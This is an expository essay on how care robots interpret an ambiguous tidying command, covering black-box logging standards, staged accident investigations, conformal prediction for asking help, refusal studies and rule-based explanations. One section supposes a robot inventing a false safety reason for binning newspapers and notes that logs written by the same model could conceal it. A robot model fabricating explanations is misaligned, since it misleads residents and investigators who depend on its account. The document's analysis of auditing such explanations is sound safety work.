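| The words of the command, with audio | Yes, optional | "Clear the junk out of Dad's room before the visitors come" |
| Who gave it, and what they may decide | No | Resident's daughter; may request tidying |
| Other speech, and whether the robot treated it as an instruction | Audio only, optional | Nothing from the father |
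| The images used to identify objects | Yes, optional | Newspapers stacked beside his chair |
| Each object's label, and what assigned it | No | "Clutter", from the image software |
| Stored notes and standing instructions used | No | Care plan, with no entry on newspapers |
| Readings compared, and the one chosen | Only a code for the chosen action, optional | Discard tissues and carton; discard newspapers too (chosen); store everything |
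| The reason for the choice | Yes, optional | Old, and unmoved for two weeks |
| Questions asked and answers received | Yes, as text, optional | None |
| Versions of the software and models | Robot version only, optional | Image model 4.1; language model 2.3 |
| Where each object went | Motor positions only, optional | Recycling bin by the kitchen, 14:10 |

The draft requires each record of the robot's operation to contain only basic items, such as the time and a checksum, a short code that helps detect corrupted data. Commands and reasons are optional, so a recorder could follow the draft without storing any. The draft's example of a reason is "obstacle detected", for a small wheeled robot turning left, and the draft was probably not written with disputes about what counts as junk in mind.

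Manufacturers could already add the missing items, because the draft allows up to 99 fields of their own. But if every manufacturer defined these fields differently, investigators would have to learn a new format for each robot. Before the draft, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposed that the black box store the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning, but left what to record, how often and how to protect privacy for later research. *HEXAR* (2026), which describes an explanation system for a home-assistance robot, argues for logging key events continuously, since nobody can anticipate everything that will need explaining.

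### Staged accidents

RoboTIPS, a British research project, tested the black box by staging accidents. Volunteers played the victims and witnesses. Investigators who hadn't seen the accident inspected the scene, interviewed the witnesses and studied the log to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat.

*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes the pilot, in which a neighbour finds an older man collapsed on his kitchen floor. His care robot, which is supposed to call for help if he stops moving, is wandering about. Two investigators correctly worked out the robot's role from the log and some unreliable testimony. According to RoboTIPS, investigators also succeeded when the team repeated the scenario in July 2022, and again in 2023 with a toy robot dog whose behaviour a software virus had changed.

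The most informative trial involved an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps a worker lift things. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged two accidents involving a warehouse worker, Paul. In the first, he scuffled with a colleague, who fell and hurt his back. In the second, a box fell on Paul's face while he was working alone. The log recorded no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul hadn't pushed his colleague. But the investigators had little confidence in this finding because a fault had stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle-sensor data. They concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power in the second accident, because every reading had dropped to zero when the box fell.

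That conclusion was correct, because the organisers had cut the power. But the team later noticed that a row of zeros could also mean a broken recorder, and recommended adding a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot was on and working. The investigators struggled to interpret the raw data and wanted a way to plot it or play it back, which level 5 of IEEE 7001 requires. They were also undecided about when to read the log. Reading it first would have helped them ask witnesses better questions, but a log can be persuasive and misleading because it covers only part of what happened.

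These trials are encouraging but small. Some of the investigators were colleagues of the researchers, and the researchers knew the right answer only because they had planned each accident. None of the trials tested whether a log can show how a robot interpreted a command. The care robot followed a predefined programme, and nobody used the exoskeleton's voice control. A useful next trial would stage the newspaper incident several times, with a different cause each time, and count how often investigators identified the cause. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) proposes suitable measures, including whether independent investigators can reconstruct a decision and whether the record has gaps in time.

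### Ethics, physical safety and the AI Act

BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, sets out a method for ethical risk assessment. Designers list the ways a robot could cause harm, including harms that aren't physical, and decide how to reduce them. Winfield and colleagues recommend using it to choose the levels a robot needs under IEEE 7001. They had earlier assessed a fictional robot teddy bear and found hazards such as addiction, deception and weak privacy, as well as overheating batteries. For the care-home robot, an assessor could list "discards something a resident treasures" as a hazard, though it might not count as one under the Machinery Regulation.

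According to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), IEEE 7007 provides ontologies, which are formal sets of concepts, definitions and axioms, for designing robots ethically. Shared definitions could help different manufacturers use the same terms for an owner or a norm in their logs, but they wouldn't be enough to determine whether a particular stack of newspapers is junk.

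ISO 13482:2014, the international safety standard for personal care robots, is the obvious one for a care home to look for. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, groups it with ISO's physical safety standards, which cover matters such as collision forces and emergency stops. None of these standards addresses how a robot handles an ambiguous instruction or when it should decline to act, so a robot could safely throw out the newspapers and still meet ISO 13482.

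The same applies to ISO's work on humanoid and legged robots. ISO 25785-1, which was still a committee draft in September 2026, will cover robots that must actively balance. These robots need their own safety rules because they may fall on somebody if they lose power. The one-armed robot in the care home moves on wheels, so the standard probably won't apply to it.

European standards for the AI Act matter more legally. Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the EU cited the first one, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, on 14 October 2026. It covers how a company runs its development and testing, but doesn't specify what a robot should say to a resident.

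Other EU standards for AI are still in development, according to Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*. One of them, on bias, opened for public comment in October. Napolitano argues that this standard's definition of fairness will in effect determine what compliance means. A transparency standard could likewise determine what counts as an explanation, so it matters who writes it. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman calls for more openness about how these standards are developed. IEEE 7001 is not a harmonised standard, so a high grade under it creates no legal presumption of conformity.

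### Can a false explanation pass?

Suppose the robot tells the father that it removed some clutter to keep his room safe, when safety had nothing to do with it. An assessor checking for level 3 would still pass the robot, because it has a "why did you just do that?" function that produces an explanation in clear speech.

The standard's definition of transparency requires honest information, so false or deceptive explanations don't comply, as Winfield and colleagues point out. A manufacturer whose robot invents reasons would be wrong to claim level 3. The care home would have grounds for complaint if it discovered the falsehood, but the levels for users don't include a test that would help it do so.

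Winikoff and colleagues make the same criticism. In one of the standard's examples, doctors must be able to ask a medical diagnosis system "why" and "what if" questions, but nothing in the assessment shows how to check that the answers match the system's actual reasons. Their own scoresheet covers how reliable the explanations are and what the developers have done to ensure this. They consider explanations reliable if they come directly from the part of the system that made the decision, or from a log of what it did. Otherwise, developers should change the circumstance the system gave as its reason and see whether its behaviour changes. If the robot says it binned the newspapers because someone might trip over them, the developers could put the stack on a high shelf and repeat the command.

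They tried the scoresheet on six systems. ChatGPT, recommending things to do in a city, could answer many types of question, but there was no information about whether its explanations reflected its real reasons. A service robot that fetched coffee kept a log of what its planner did and why, so its explanations were reliable, but developers had to extract them by hand. The chatbot would score higher on IEEE 7001's scale for users, even though the robot's explanations would be more useful to a father who wants to know what really happened to his newspapers. Only the scoresheet's authors had used it, and a manufacturer could simply tick "high".

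The investigators' scale offers better protection because an investigator can compare what the robot said with its log. In *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues warn investigators not to accept a robot's own account without checking it. They also say that judges may trust it too readily because they assume that machines don't lie or misremember.

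But level 4 requires only that the log contain reasons, and a manufacturer could have the same language model that talks to the father write them. The checksum wouldn't expose this, since it shows only that the data hasn't been corrupted. The log is a check on those reasons only if each part of the system records its own output as it runs. If an investigator finds that the image software stored the label "clutter" before the arm moved, she has evidence against the claim about safety. A log that holds only the language model's summary may contain the same false reason.

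## When should a robot ask or refuse instead of acting?

Asking a question reveals how the robot has interpreted a command before it acts, whereas a log shows this only after the newspapers are gone. If the robot asks the daughter, "Should I put the newspapers in the recycling or in the cupboard?", anyone listening learns that it classes the newspapers as junk and is unsure what "clear out" means. A refusal also reveals the robot's interpretation if it includes an explanation, and Scheutz and colleagues want robots to give their reasons when they reject an instruction. "I can't throw those away unless your father agrees" tells the daughter how the robot interpreted her request and which norm stopped it.

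### How KnowNo decides to ask

The simplest way to make a robot ask for help is to show its language model a few examples of robots doing so. *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen tasks, calls this the least transparent method. Other systems ask when the model's two highest-scoring options have almost the same score, but someone has to decide how small the gap must be.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) calculates the threshold from data instead. Its system, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one. The language model generates four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question with these five lettered options, and the probability it gives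 each letter is its confidence in that option.

Calibration takes place before the robot starts work. The researchers collected 400 example scenarios and marked the correct option in each. For every scenario they calculated a nonconformity score:

κ = 1 − (the model's confidence in the correct option)

A high score means that the model gave the right answer little credit. The engineers then choose a failure rate they can tolerate, ε, and sort the N scores from lowest to highest. The score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, is called q̂. With 400 scenarios and a tolerated failure rate of 15%, q̂ is the 341st score. The threshold is 1 − q̂, and the robot keeps every option whose confidence reaches it. If one option remains, the robot acts on it, and otherwise it asks. The guarantee is:

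P(the correct option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

This works because a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to land at any of the 401 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 341 in 401 chance, or just over 85%, of scoring no worse than the 341st example. That figure is an average over the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Ren and colleagues calibrate a little more strictly, so that the target holds with 99% probability for the one set they have.

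For the daughter's command, suppose that calibration has produced a threshold of 0.20 and the model gives these scores, which are only illustrative:

| Reading | Confidence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the newspapers too | 0.48 | Yes |
| Store everything out of sight | 0.34 | Yes |
| Discard only the tissues and carton | 0.13 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | No |

Two readings remain, so the robot asks whether to throw the newspapers away or put them in the cupboard. This is much better than acting on the highest-scoring reading, which was to put them in the bin. But the question no longer includes the reading her father would prefer, which is to leave his newspapers alone. KnowNo relies on the person to stop the robot if the right option is missing, and the daughter might not think of that.

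The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, now a very old model, it favoured options D and E regardless of their content. KnowNo still met its target, but it asked for help in 86% of tasks, compared with 67% for a better model.

In a kitchen test, a real robot put things in a drawer or in recycling, compost and landfill bins. It asked for help in 67% of trials. With help, it chose a correct plan 87% of the time, against 62% without. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's likes and dislikes, only some of which the model knew. It asked at least one question in 92% of trials. Both rates are high. Today's models should need less help, but a robot that has to guess at someone's preferences will always have a reason to ask.

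Later work keeps the basic method. *CoFineLLM* (2025) uses the same calibration and threshold but also fine-tunes the language model that does the planning. *ENCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that follow navigation instructions.

### What if there is no correct reading?

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) names exchangeability as the main statistical one, which roughly means that the new case could swap places with any calibration case without changing the statistics. Calibrating on examples from office kitchens therefore gives no guarantee for residents' bedrooms. Ren and colleagues add that the text given to the model must describe the objects fully. If the image software has written "clutter" instead of "newspapers", no option will mention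 newspapers, so the robot will not ask about them. The person must also answer faithfully, which becomes less likely when the robot asks many questions.

The guarantee also gives every error the same weight, so a robot that handled every tissue correctly could meet an 85% target even if it mishandled every treasured possession.

For a word like "junk", the most serious assumption is that each scenario has one correct option. Ren and colleagues extend the method to cases with several acceptable options, such as bringing either of two sodas, but not to cases where people disagree about what is acceptable. They suggest that a robot could eventually collect its calibration examples at home from its user, who would state what they really wanted. The robot's standard of success would then depend on whether the daughter or her father marks the right answers. If the daughter does, "correct" means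 whatever she intended, and the robot could meet its target while regularly discarding things her father wants to keep.

Sometimes there is a right answer about what the daughter meant, and the robot can try to work it out. But she may not have thought about the newspapers at all when she spoke, in which case her reply to the robot is a new decision rather than a report of what she had in mind. The robot can use the statistics to recognize when it is unsure of her wishes, but it can't use them to decide when those wishes should prevail.

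Sun and colleagues instead criticize KnowNo for overlooking vagueness, although it handles ambiguity and uncertainty. They contrast it with a planner called OSSA. When someone tells OSSA to clear a table, it puts a whole apple in the cabinet but asks what to do with a cut one. For a word like "junk", asking about one doubtful object works better than asking the daughter to choose between complete plans, because she may want the magazines thrown out and the newspapers kept.

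Two systems for surgical robots check only whether an instruction is ambiguous, so they don't need a single correct reading of it. *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) calibrates on 40 instructions that people labelled as ambiguous or not, and *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) on 120 pairs of instructions and images. In both, the robot can turn to the surgeon when the result is "ambiguous" or "uncertain". A care home could copy this by labelling "junk" as ambiguous whenever the robot has no record of the owner's view. It would have to specify when the robot may not decide alone, but it wouldn't have to define junk in advance.

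### Asking "which one?" can suggest willingness

A question can also mislead people about what the robot would do. If the robot asks, "Should the newspapers go in the recycling or the general waste?", the father will conclude that it is willing to throw them out, even if a later check would have stopped it. Many robots ask as soon as they find an ambiguous phrase, before checking whether the action is permissible.

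Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, tested how such questions affect people. Sixty Americans imagined a robot beside two important laboratory computers and rated how permissible it would be to destroy one. About half then imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer" and the robot asking whether they meant the left or the right one. The others imagined the same exchange with "inspect" instead of "destroy". Everyone then rated the destruction again. Those who had imagined the "destroy" exchange became more inclined to think that the robot would find destroying a computer permissible, and to find it permissible themselves.

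The evidence was strong for both changes. A Bayes factor measures how much more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there isn't, and a factor over 100 usually counts as decisive. Here it was about 9,400 for the robot's supposed view and 107 for people's own.

In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) repeated the experiment with videos of a real robot and the command "knock over the computer". The 58 participants were split evenly between the two versions. Both effects were large, at about one standard deviation, with Bayes factors of 331 and 310.

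These experiments can't show that the robot's question caused the change. Jackson and Williams point out that hearing a person make the request, or just thinking about it again, might have been enough. Their next experiment, reported in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2022), deals with this by keeping the request the same. Eighty people watched someone alone in an office tell a robot to steal the cash box. In one video the robot asked whether to steal the green box or the red one, and in the other it said it couldn't steal either because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the robot ask the question found the theft more permissible (Bayes factor 19) and were much more likely to think the robot would too (Bayes factor about 12,900).

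So the robot's reply matters, although this may be because refusing strengthened the norm rather than because asking weakened it. All three experiments relied on ratings given immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether the effect lasts or changes what people do. Still, a care home has some reason to worry that staff who often hear a robot ask which bin to use for residents' belongings will start to see throwing them away as normal.

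### Judging each reading before asking

Jackson and Williams's remedy is to check every reading for permissibility first, and only then decide whether to ask. Their software works as follows:

1. It lists the possible readings of the command.
2. For each reading, it makes a temporary copy of what the robot knows about the world and looks for a series of actions that would carry out the command.
3. It rejects the reading if this would involve a forbidden action or a forbidden result, or if the robot couldn't do it, and stores the reason.
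4. If no reading is left, the robot refuses and gives the reason for each one. If one is left, it states that assumption and acts. If several are left, it asks about those and leaves out the rest.

In a simulated demonstration, the robot faced two notebooks, a plastic vase, and a fragile vase. It asked which notebook the person meant when told to get "the notebook", but refused to destroy either one when told to destroy "the notebook". When told to get "the vase", it said it assumed the person meant the plastic one, explained that fetching the fragile one was forbidden, and went ahead.

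Suppose the care home forbids the robot to discard a resident's belongings without his agreement. The check then removes the reading in which the robot bins the newspapers, and the robot can ask whether to put them in the cupboard or leave them where they are. Her father could live with either option, and the question no longer implies that his newspapers are rubbish. But this works only if someone has written the rule and the image software identifies the newspapers as his.

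If engineers combine this check with KnowNo, removing the forbidden reading leaves scores of 0.34, 0.13 and 0.05. Only the first reaches 0.20, so the robot would put everything in the cupboard without asking. If the software rescales the scores to add up to one, they become about 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. Two now reach 0.20, so the robot asks. The engineers would have to repeat the calibration with the check in place, since the old guarantee doesn't cover the new scores.

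### Five reasons to refuse

In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) list five conditions a command must meet before a robot accepts it. Each can fail separately, and each failure gives the daughter a different reason and next step.

| Condition | A refusal in the care home | What the daughter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it? | "I don't know how to pack newspapers into a box." | Show it, or ask for something simpler |
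| Capacity: is it physically able to? | "That stack is too heavy for my arm." | Split the stack |
| Priority and timing: can it do it now? | "I'm delivering lunches until one o'clock." | Wait |
| Social role: does it have to obey this person about this? | "I can tidy for you, but only your father can ask me to throw out his things." | Ask him |
| Permissibility: would it break a norm? | "I'm not allowed to throw out a resident's things without his agreement." | Get his agreement, or drop the request |

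Their software turns the last two conditions into a rule. The robot adopts a goal only if someone's role obliges it to and no principle permits it to decline. The software reserves some goals for administrators, so a care home could let relatives order tidying but let only the resident order the disposal of belongings.

In the demonstration, a person tells a small robot to walk forward where there is nothing to stand on. The robot refuses because there is "no support ahead". When the person repeats the order, the robot replies that this would be unsafe. The person then promises to catch it, and it walks. Because the robot gave its reason, the person knew what would change its decision. The exchange also shows a risk. The daughter could just as easily say "He doesn't mind", so for disposal, the robot should need to hear that from him.

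The demonstration was only a proof of concept. Its one moral principle let the robot decline anything that might harm an agent, but that principle would not have protected the newspapers. The programmers had also hand-crafted the part that found the reasons for refusal.

Sometimes a command fails two conditions at once. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between ways a robot could refuse commands that were both wrong and difficult for it. The commands ranged from pushing an empty cup onto someone to throwing hot coffee at her. They conclude that the robot should consistently give the moral reason and add the practical one only in some contexts. This makes sense in the newspaper example, because if the robot says only that the stack is too heavy, the daughter may reasonably carry it to the bin herself.

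### How blunt should a refusal be?

Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, showed 58 people videos of a robot teaching two students a board game. When one student leaves the room, the other asks the robot either for a hint or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet. The robot either asks whether the student should be requesting this or says outright that it is wrong. Every participant saw all four combinations.

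People found the rebuke far too harsh for the hint and liked the robot less after it. Weaker evidence suggested that the gentle question was too soft for the wallet, but the question didn't make the robot less likeable. Jackson and colleagues conclude that if a robot can't judge how serious a request is, it should choose the gentler response.

A gentle refusal should still be direct, however. Mott, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *We Don’t Ask Such Things*, tested four styles of refusal on 200 people online, following an earlier laboratory study with 31 engineering students. The requests ranged from tampering with a colleague's pay to playing a prank. On a seven-point scale, people rated the two direct styles as more effective (5.2 for plain speech and 5.1 for formal politeness) than friendly informality (4.6) or hints (4.1). They rated formal politeness, which is direct but apologetic and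 defers to rules, as the most appropriate (6.1).

The two experiments' findings are fairly compatible if the robot refuses plainly without scolding. In both, though, most of the requests were obviously improper, whereas the daughter is only tidying up for visitors and has probably forgotten how much her father likes his newspapers. The robot could say, "I'm sorry, I can't throw away your father's newspapers unless he agrees. Would you like me to ask him?" Some of Mott and colleagues' participants also wanted to know whether the robot would report the request. The daughter might wonder too, so the care home should have an answer.

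### When a wrong guess can't be undone

A robot that asks about every trivial choice is not much use, and people will soon answer yes without listening. TAIRC's *A Reliability Test for Ambiguous Instructions*, which concerns language models rather than robots, argues that the choice between asking and acting should depend on the consequences of being wrong. A system can proceed with a low-stakes, reversible task if it states its assumption, but it should ask when the missing information would materially change the outcome. TAIRC also warns against judging a system by how often it asks, because it can score well by asking pointless questions.

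TAIRC's suggested test, which a care home could easily adapt, uses three versions of each task. The robot should ask about "Clear out the junk", but not about "Bin the tissues and the carton, and leave the newspapers", which supplies the missing information, or "Put the empty carton in the bin", which was clear from the start. If it asks in all three cases, it is annoying people with needless questions rather than being careful.

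Jackson and Williams note that a telephone menu can often save time by guessing, but that a robot's wrong physical action usually takes more effort to repair than asking a question would have taken.

Some invented numbers show why irreversibility matters. Suppose a question causes one unit of annoyance. Putting the newspapers in the cupboard when the daughter wanted something else causes two, because someone has to move them again. Binning them wrongly causes 200. If we treat the model's scores as true probabilities, which they may not be, binning has a 52% chance of being wrong and an expected annoyance of 104 units. That makes it by far the worst reading to act on, even though it is the most probable. Storing has a 66% chance of being wrong but an expected annoyance of only 1.3 units. The robot should therefore ask, and if nobody is there to answer, it should put the newspapers in the cupboard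 and tell people where they are.

Even this understates the harm of throwing away the newspapers, since the father loses them whether or not the robot understood his daughter correctly. So the rule that he must agree before the robot discards his belongings should apply however confident the model is. For everything else, the robot can mostly act first and then report what it did.

Turning away a visitor, like throwing something away, can be an irreversible mistake. If the robot follows "keep the visitors away from him" too strictly and turns away a sister who has travelled for hours, they lose the afternoon they would have spent together.

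## How can a robot that reasons with explicit rules explain itself?

A robot that refuses forbidden commands needs written rules, and it can give those rules as its reasons. If it chose its action by comparing its options against a list of rules, it can answer "why?" by putting that comparison into English. The answer will be true because it describes the calculation that led to the action. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020), by researchers at Tufts University, gives the full algorithm. Arnold and colleagues use it to show how a robot could give the causal, purposive and normative accounts they ask for.

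### Rules about time

Ordinary logic can express that the newspapers are in the bin, but not that they must never go there. Temporal logic adds the time operators "next" (X), "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U). With ¬ for "not", G¬(blocking the door) means that the robot never blocks the door. "Until" covers rules such as "wait outside until the nurse opens the door".

The Tufts group's Violation Enumeration Language extends temporal logic to deal with objects. It can express "some" and "every" and count how many objects a rule fails for. In the rules below, ⟨x⟩ marks the objects to count and ∧ means "and".

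The group's example is a robot that goes shopping for its owner, who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one of them, but it is able to walk out without paying. It has two rules:

⟨x⟩. F(leftStore ∧ holding(x))

⟨x⟩. G¬(leftStore ∧ holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x))

The robot's first rule is to leave the store with as many objects as possible, and its second is never to leave with one it hasn't paid for. If it buys the glasses and leaves the watch behind, it breaks the first rule once. If it buys the watch and steals the glasses, it breaks only the second rule, also once.

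Priorities and weights determine which of these is better. Rules with the same priority can be traded off according to their weights. The robot prefers k₁ violations of one rule to k₂ violations of another if k₁w₁ < k₂w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the rules' weights. If the two shop rules had equal priority and equal weight, stealing the glasses would be as good as leaving them behind.

Rules with different priorities can't be traded off. Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with a party: nobody should kill a guest to avoid forgetting names, however many they might forget. In the shop, the rule against stealing has the higher priority, so no number of extra objects could justify one theft.

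To find the best behaviour, the software first turns each rule into a finite state machine, which tracks whether the rule has been satisfied or broken so far. It combines these machines with a model of the shop, so that each state records where everything is and the status of each rule. It then uses value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of how well things can turn out from each state until the estimates settle. It compares outcomes by the highest-priority rules first and uses lower ones only to break ties. The robot picks up the glasses, buys them and leaves, though buying the watch would have been just as good.

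### Three answers to "why?"

When someone asks why something happened, the algorithm works through three cases:

1. **The premise is false.** If someone asks why the robot didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses.
2. **No alternative was possible.** If someone asks why it didn't buy everything, it replies that this was impossible.
3. **An alternative was possible.** If someone asks why it didn't leave with everything, it replies that it could have, but that this would have broken more important rules.

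In the third case, the software has to choose which alternative to discuss. It adds the opposite of what happened as a new top-priority rule and plans again, which produces the best behaviour that would have made the questioner's alternative happen. The person can then ask how the robot would have done it (by picking up both objects and paying only for the watch), which rule that would have broken, and why that would have been worse.

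Sometimes a robot had an alternative that was no worse than what it did, and it can say so. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a person asks why the robot bought the glasses. The robot replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, and that it would have bought the watch instead. This answer is unusually honest, since many people would invent a reason for preferring the glasses.

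Kasenberg and colleagues showed 89 people transcripts of such conversations. They compared their system with two simpler ones, one that gave vague answers and one that inserted the logical formulas almost word for word. People who read the full system's answers rated their own understanding higher, both of what the robot meant and of how it made decisions. They also trusted it more than the system that inserted formulas, but the difference in trust between it and the vague system fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers didn't test whether people could predict what the robot would do next.

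An explanation that doesn't come from the robot's reasoning can sound much like one that does. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes a chat system for remote vehicles, such as underwater ones. An expert watched videos of missions and explained aloud what the vehicle was doing, and the researchers turned these remarks into a decision tree. When an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up, the system offers two possible reasons, each with medium confidence. This method works with any control software because it doesn't use the software's internal workings. The operator gets an expert's interpretation, which may be right but isn't a record of why the vehicle moved.

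### Changing the rules by talking

People can also change the robot's rules in conversation, as Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) show in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*. If someone says "You must not leave the store" after the robot has left, the robot adds the rule and, when asked, says that it broke it. "You may leave the store" removes the rule. A person can also use "suppose" to describe a hypothetical change. If told to suppose that it didn't have to leave with everything, the robot replies that it would simply have left, and that this would have broken no rules. If the person then says "Make it so", the robot adopts the change.

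This would let a care manager test a policy before any relative gives an order. But a new rule automatically outranks all the old ones, and the system doesn't check who is speaking. The daughter could override a rule that protects her father's property by saying "You must bin the newspapers". Kasenberg and colleagues suggest letting only trusted users remove rules and making some moral rules impossible to remove. A care home would also need to restrict who can add rules.

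### What the method leaves out

The explanation algorithm assumes that the world is deterministic, so each action always has the same result, and that the robot knows exactly how that world works and can observe all of it. But in the father's room, the arm may drop things, the visitors may come early, and the robot can't see what he still means to read. Arnold and colleagues say that the method must work without these assumptions before it can run on a physical robot, and that it isn't obvious how a robot should then explain a decision based on probabilities.

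The language is limited too. The planner can follow complicated rules, but the robot can discuss only those that consist of one "always" or "eventually" and a list of facts joined by "and", so it can't discuss a rule containing "until" or "or". People also have to phrase their questions in particular ways. The robot can't explain why something was impossible. For example, it tells its owner that it couldn't buy everything, but not that it lacked the money.

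Finally, the robot has no model of its listener. It answers only the question it is asked, so a person who doesn't know which follow-up question to ask may never learn the reason. A later paper, *How can LLMs learn to 'read the room'?* (Vazquez, 2026), describes COMPASS, a proof of concept that adapts a language model's explanations of a plan to the listener's role and estimated attention. On a building site, a manager would hear about costs and deadlines, and a worker would hear the next steps. Vazquez also asks how to check that such an explanation is faithful when the plan is new and there is no reference text to compare it with.

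The method's running time can also grow exponentially with the number of rules. Kasenberg and colleagues call the planner "impractical for nontrivial domains" on their conference poster. A care home would need rules on hygiene, fire, privacy and property, which is already more than the shop example has.

### The daughter's command as two rules

Suppose, though, that the method worked at this scale. Engineers could turn the daughter's command and the care home's policy on belongings into two rules:

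⟨x⟩. G¬(visitorsHere ∧ junk(x) ∧ ¬binned(x))

⟨x⟩. G¬(binned(x) ∧ possession(x) ∧ ¬agreed(x))

The first rule is that visitors should never be in the room while any junk is out of the bin. The second rule, which has higher priority, is that the robot must never bin a possession unless its owner has agreed. The room contains five items, all of which the image software labels as junk: the used tissues, the carton and three stacks of newspapers. The table shows how often each behaviour breaks the rules when the software also labels the newspapers as possessions, and when it doesn't.

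| What the robot bins | Violations of the clearing rule | Violations of the property rule if the newspapers count as possessions | Violations of the property rule if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tissues and carton | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If the newspapers count as possessions, the robot bins only the tissues and carton. When the daughter asks why it left the newspapers, it can tell her that binning them would have broken a more important rule, and that her father hadn't agreed. This explanation is very good because it is true, it shows that the home ranks his property above her wish for a tidy room, and she can learn from it what to do next. The robot's choice also depends on the rules' priorities. If the rules had equal priority and the clearing rule had twice the weight, the penalty would be six for leaving the newspapers and three for binning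 them, so the robot would bin them.

If the newspapers aren't labelled as possessions, the robot bins everything and breaks no rules, even though the rules themselves haven't changed. When the father asks why it binned his newspapers, it replies that it could have avoided this, but only by breaking more important rules. The system uses this stock phrase whenever the alternative is worse, so it refers to "more important rules" even though the only rule at stake was the one about tidying.

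If he asks which rule, the robot will answer with something like "Visitors would have been here while the newspapers, which are junk, were not in the bin." It states as settled fact that the newspapers are junk, just as the shopping robot mentions glasses "which I had not bought". But he and the robot disagree about whether the newspapers are junk, and no record can resolve that as it could for whether someone has paid for the glasses.

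He could ask directly why the newspapers are junk. The algorithm would look for a behaviour that would have made them not junk, but nothing the robot can do changes the label. This is the second case, so the robot would answer that it was impossible for the newspapers not to be junk. Asking it to "suppose" wouldn't help either, because that command lets people change the rules but not the facts.

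The method therefore explains the trade-off between the rules but not the judgement that matters most to the father, namely which objects count as "junk" or as a "possession". Another part of the system makes that judgement. This will usually be a learned model, whose explanations are harder to trust.

Whoever translates "clear out" as "binned" makes another judgement. If the first rule had only required junk to be out of the room, the robot could have put the newspapers in the cupboard. But if the newspapers still didn't count as possessions, the bin and the cupboard would have been equally good, and the planner could have picked the bin arbitrarily.

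Engineers could add rules that define junk, for example as anything old that nobody has moved for two weeks. The robot could then report that definition, and the father could object to it, though the robot would still misclassify some of his things.

The cautious rule, which lets the robot bin only food waste and used tissues without the owner's agreement, works better here. If the robot failed to recognise a tissue, it would leave the tissue where it was, and it would answer the father by citing what he had or hadn't said rather than a label.

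### Correcting the listener's picture

Model reconciliation starts with what the listener believes about the robot's task, rather than with the robot's rules. It assumes that a plan puzzles people when their model of the task differs from the robot's, so an explanation should correct their model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as a change to the person's model that makes the robot's best plan the best one in that model too.

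Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give the example of a Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this expects the robot to pick up a block, drive to another location and put it down, so the extra step of tucking in its arm looks pointless. The explanation is that the robot can't move until its arm is tucked. Once the person knows this, they couldn't come up with a better plan than the robot's.

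In symbols, π* is the robot's plan and M̂ is the person's model after the explanation. The explanation is complete if:

C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂)

The software searches for the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that makes the robot's plan a lowest-cost plan in that model. For the Fetch robot, one correction is enough. The person still doesn't know that the robot must also lower its body, because this plan makes sense without that fact. A later plan might not make sense without it. Chakraborti and colleagues also define a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever the person learns afterwards.

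People seem to explain things similarly when they have to be brief. In a follow-up study, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) asked students to explain a route to a teammate whose map was out of date. Most of the 12 students who had no limit marked every difference between the maps, while the 10 who had to use as little information as possible mostly marked only the differences that mattered. Both groups were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many students added written comments.

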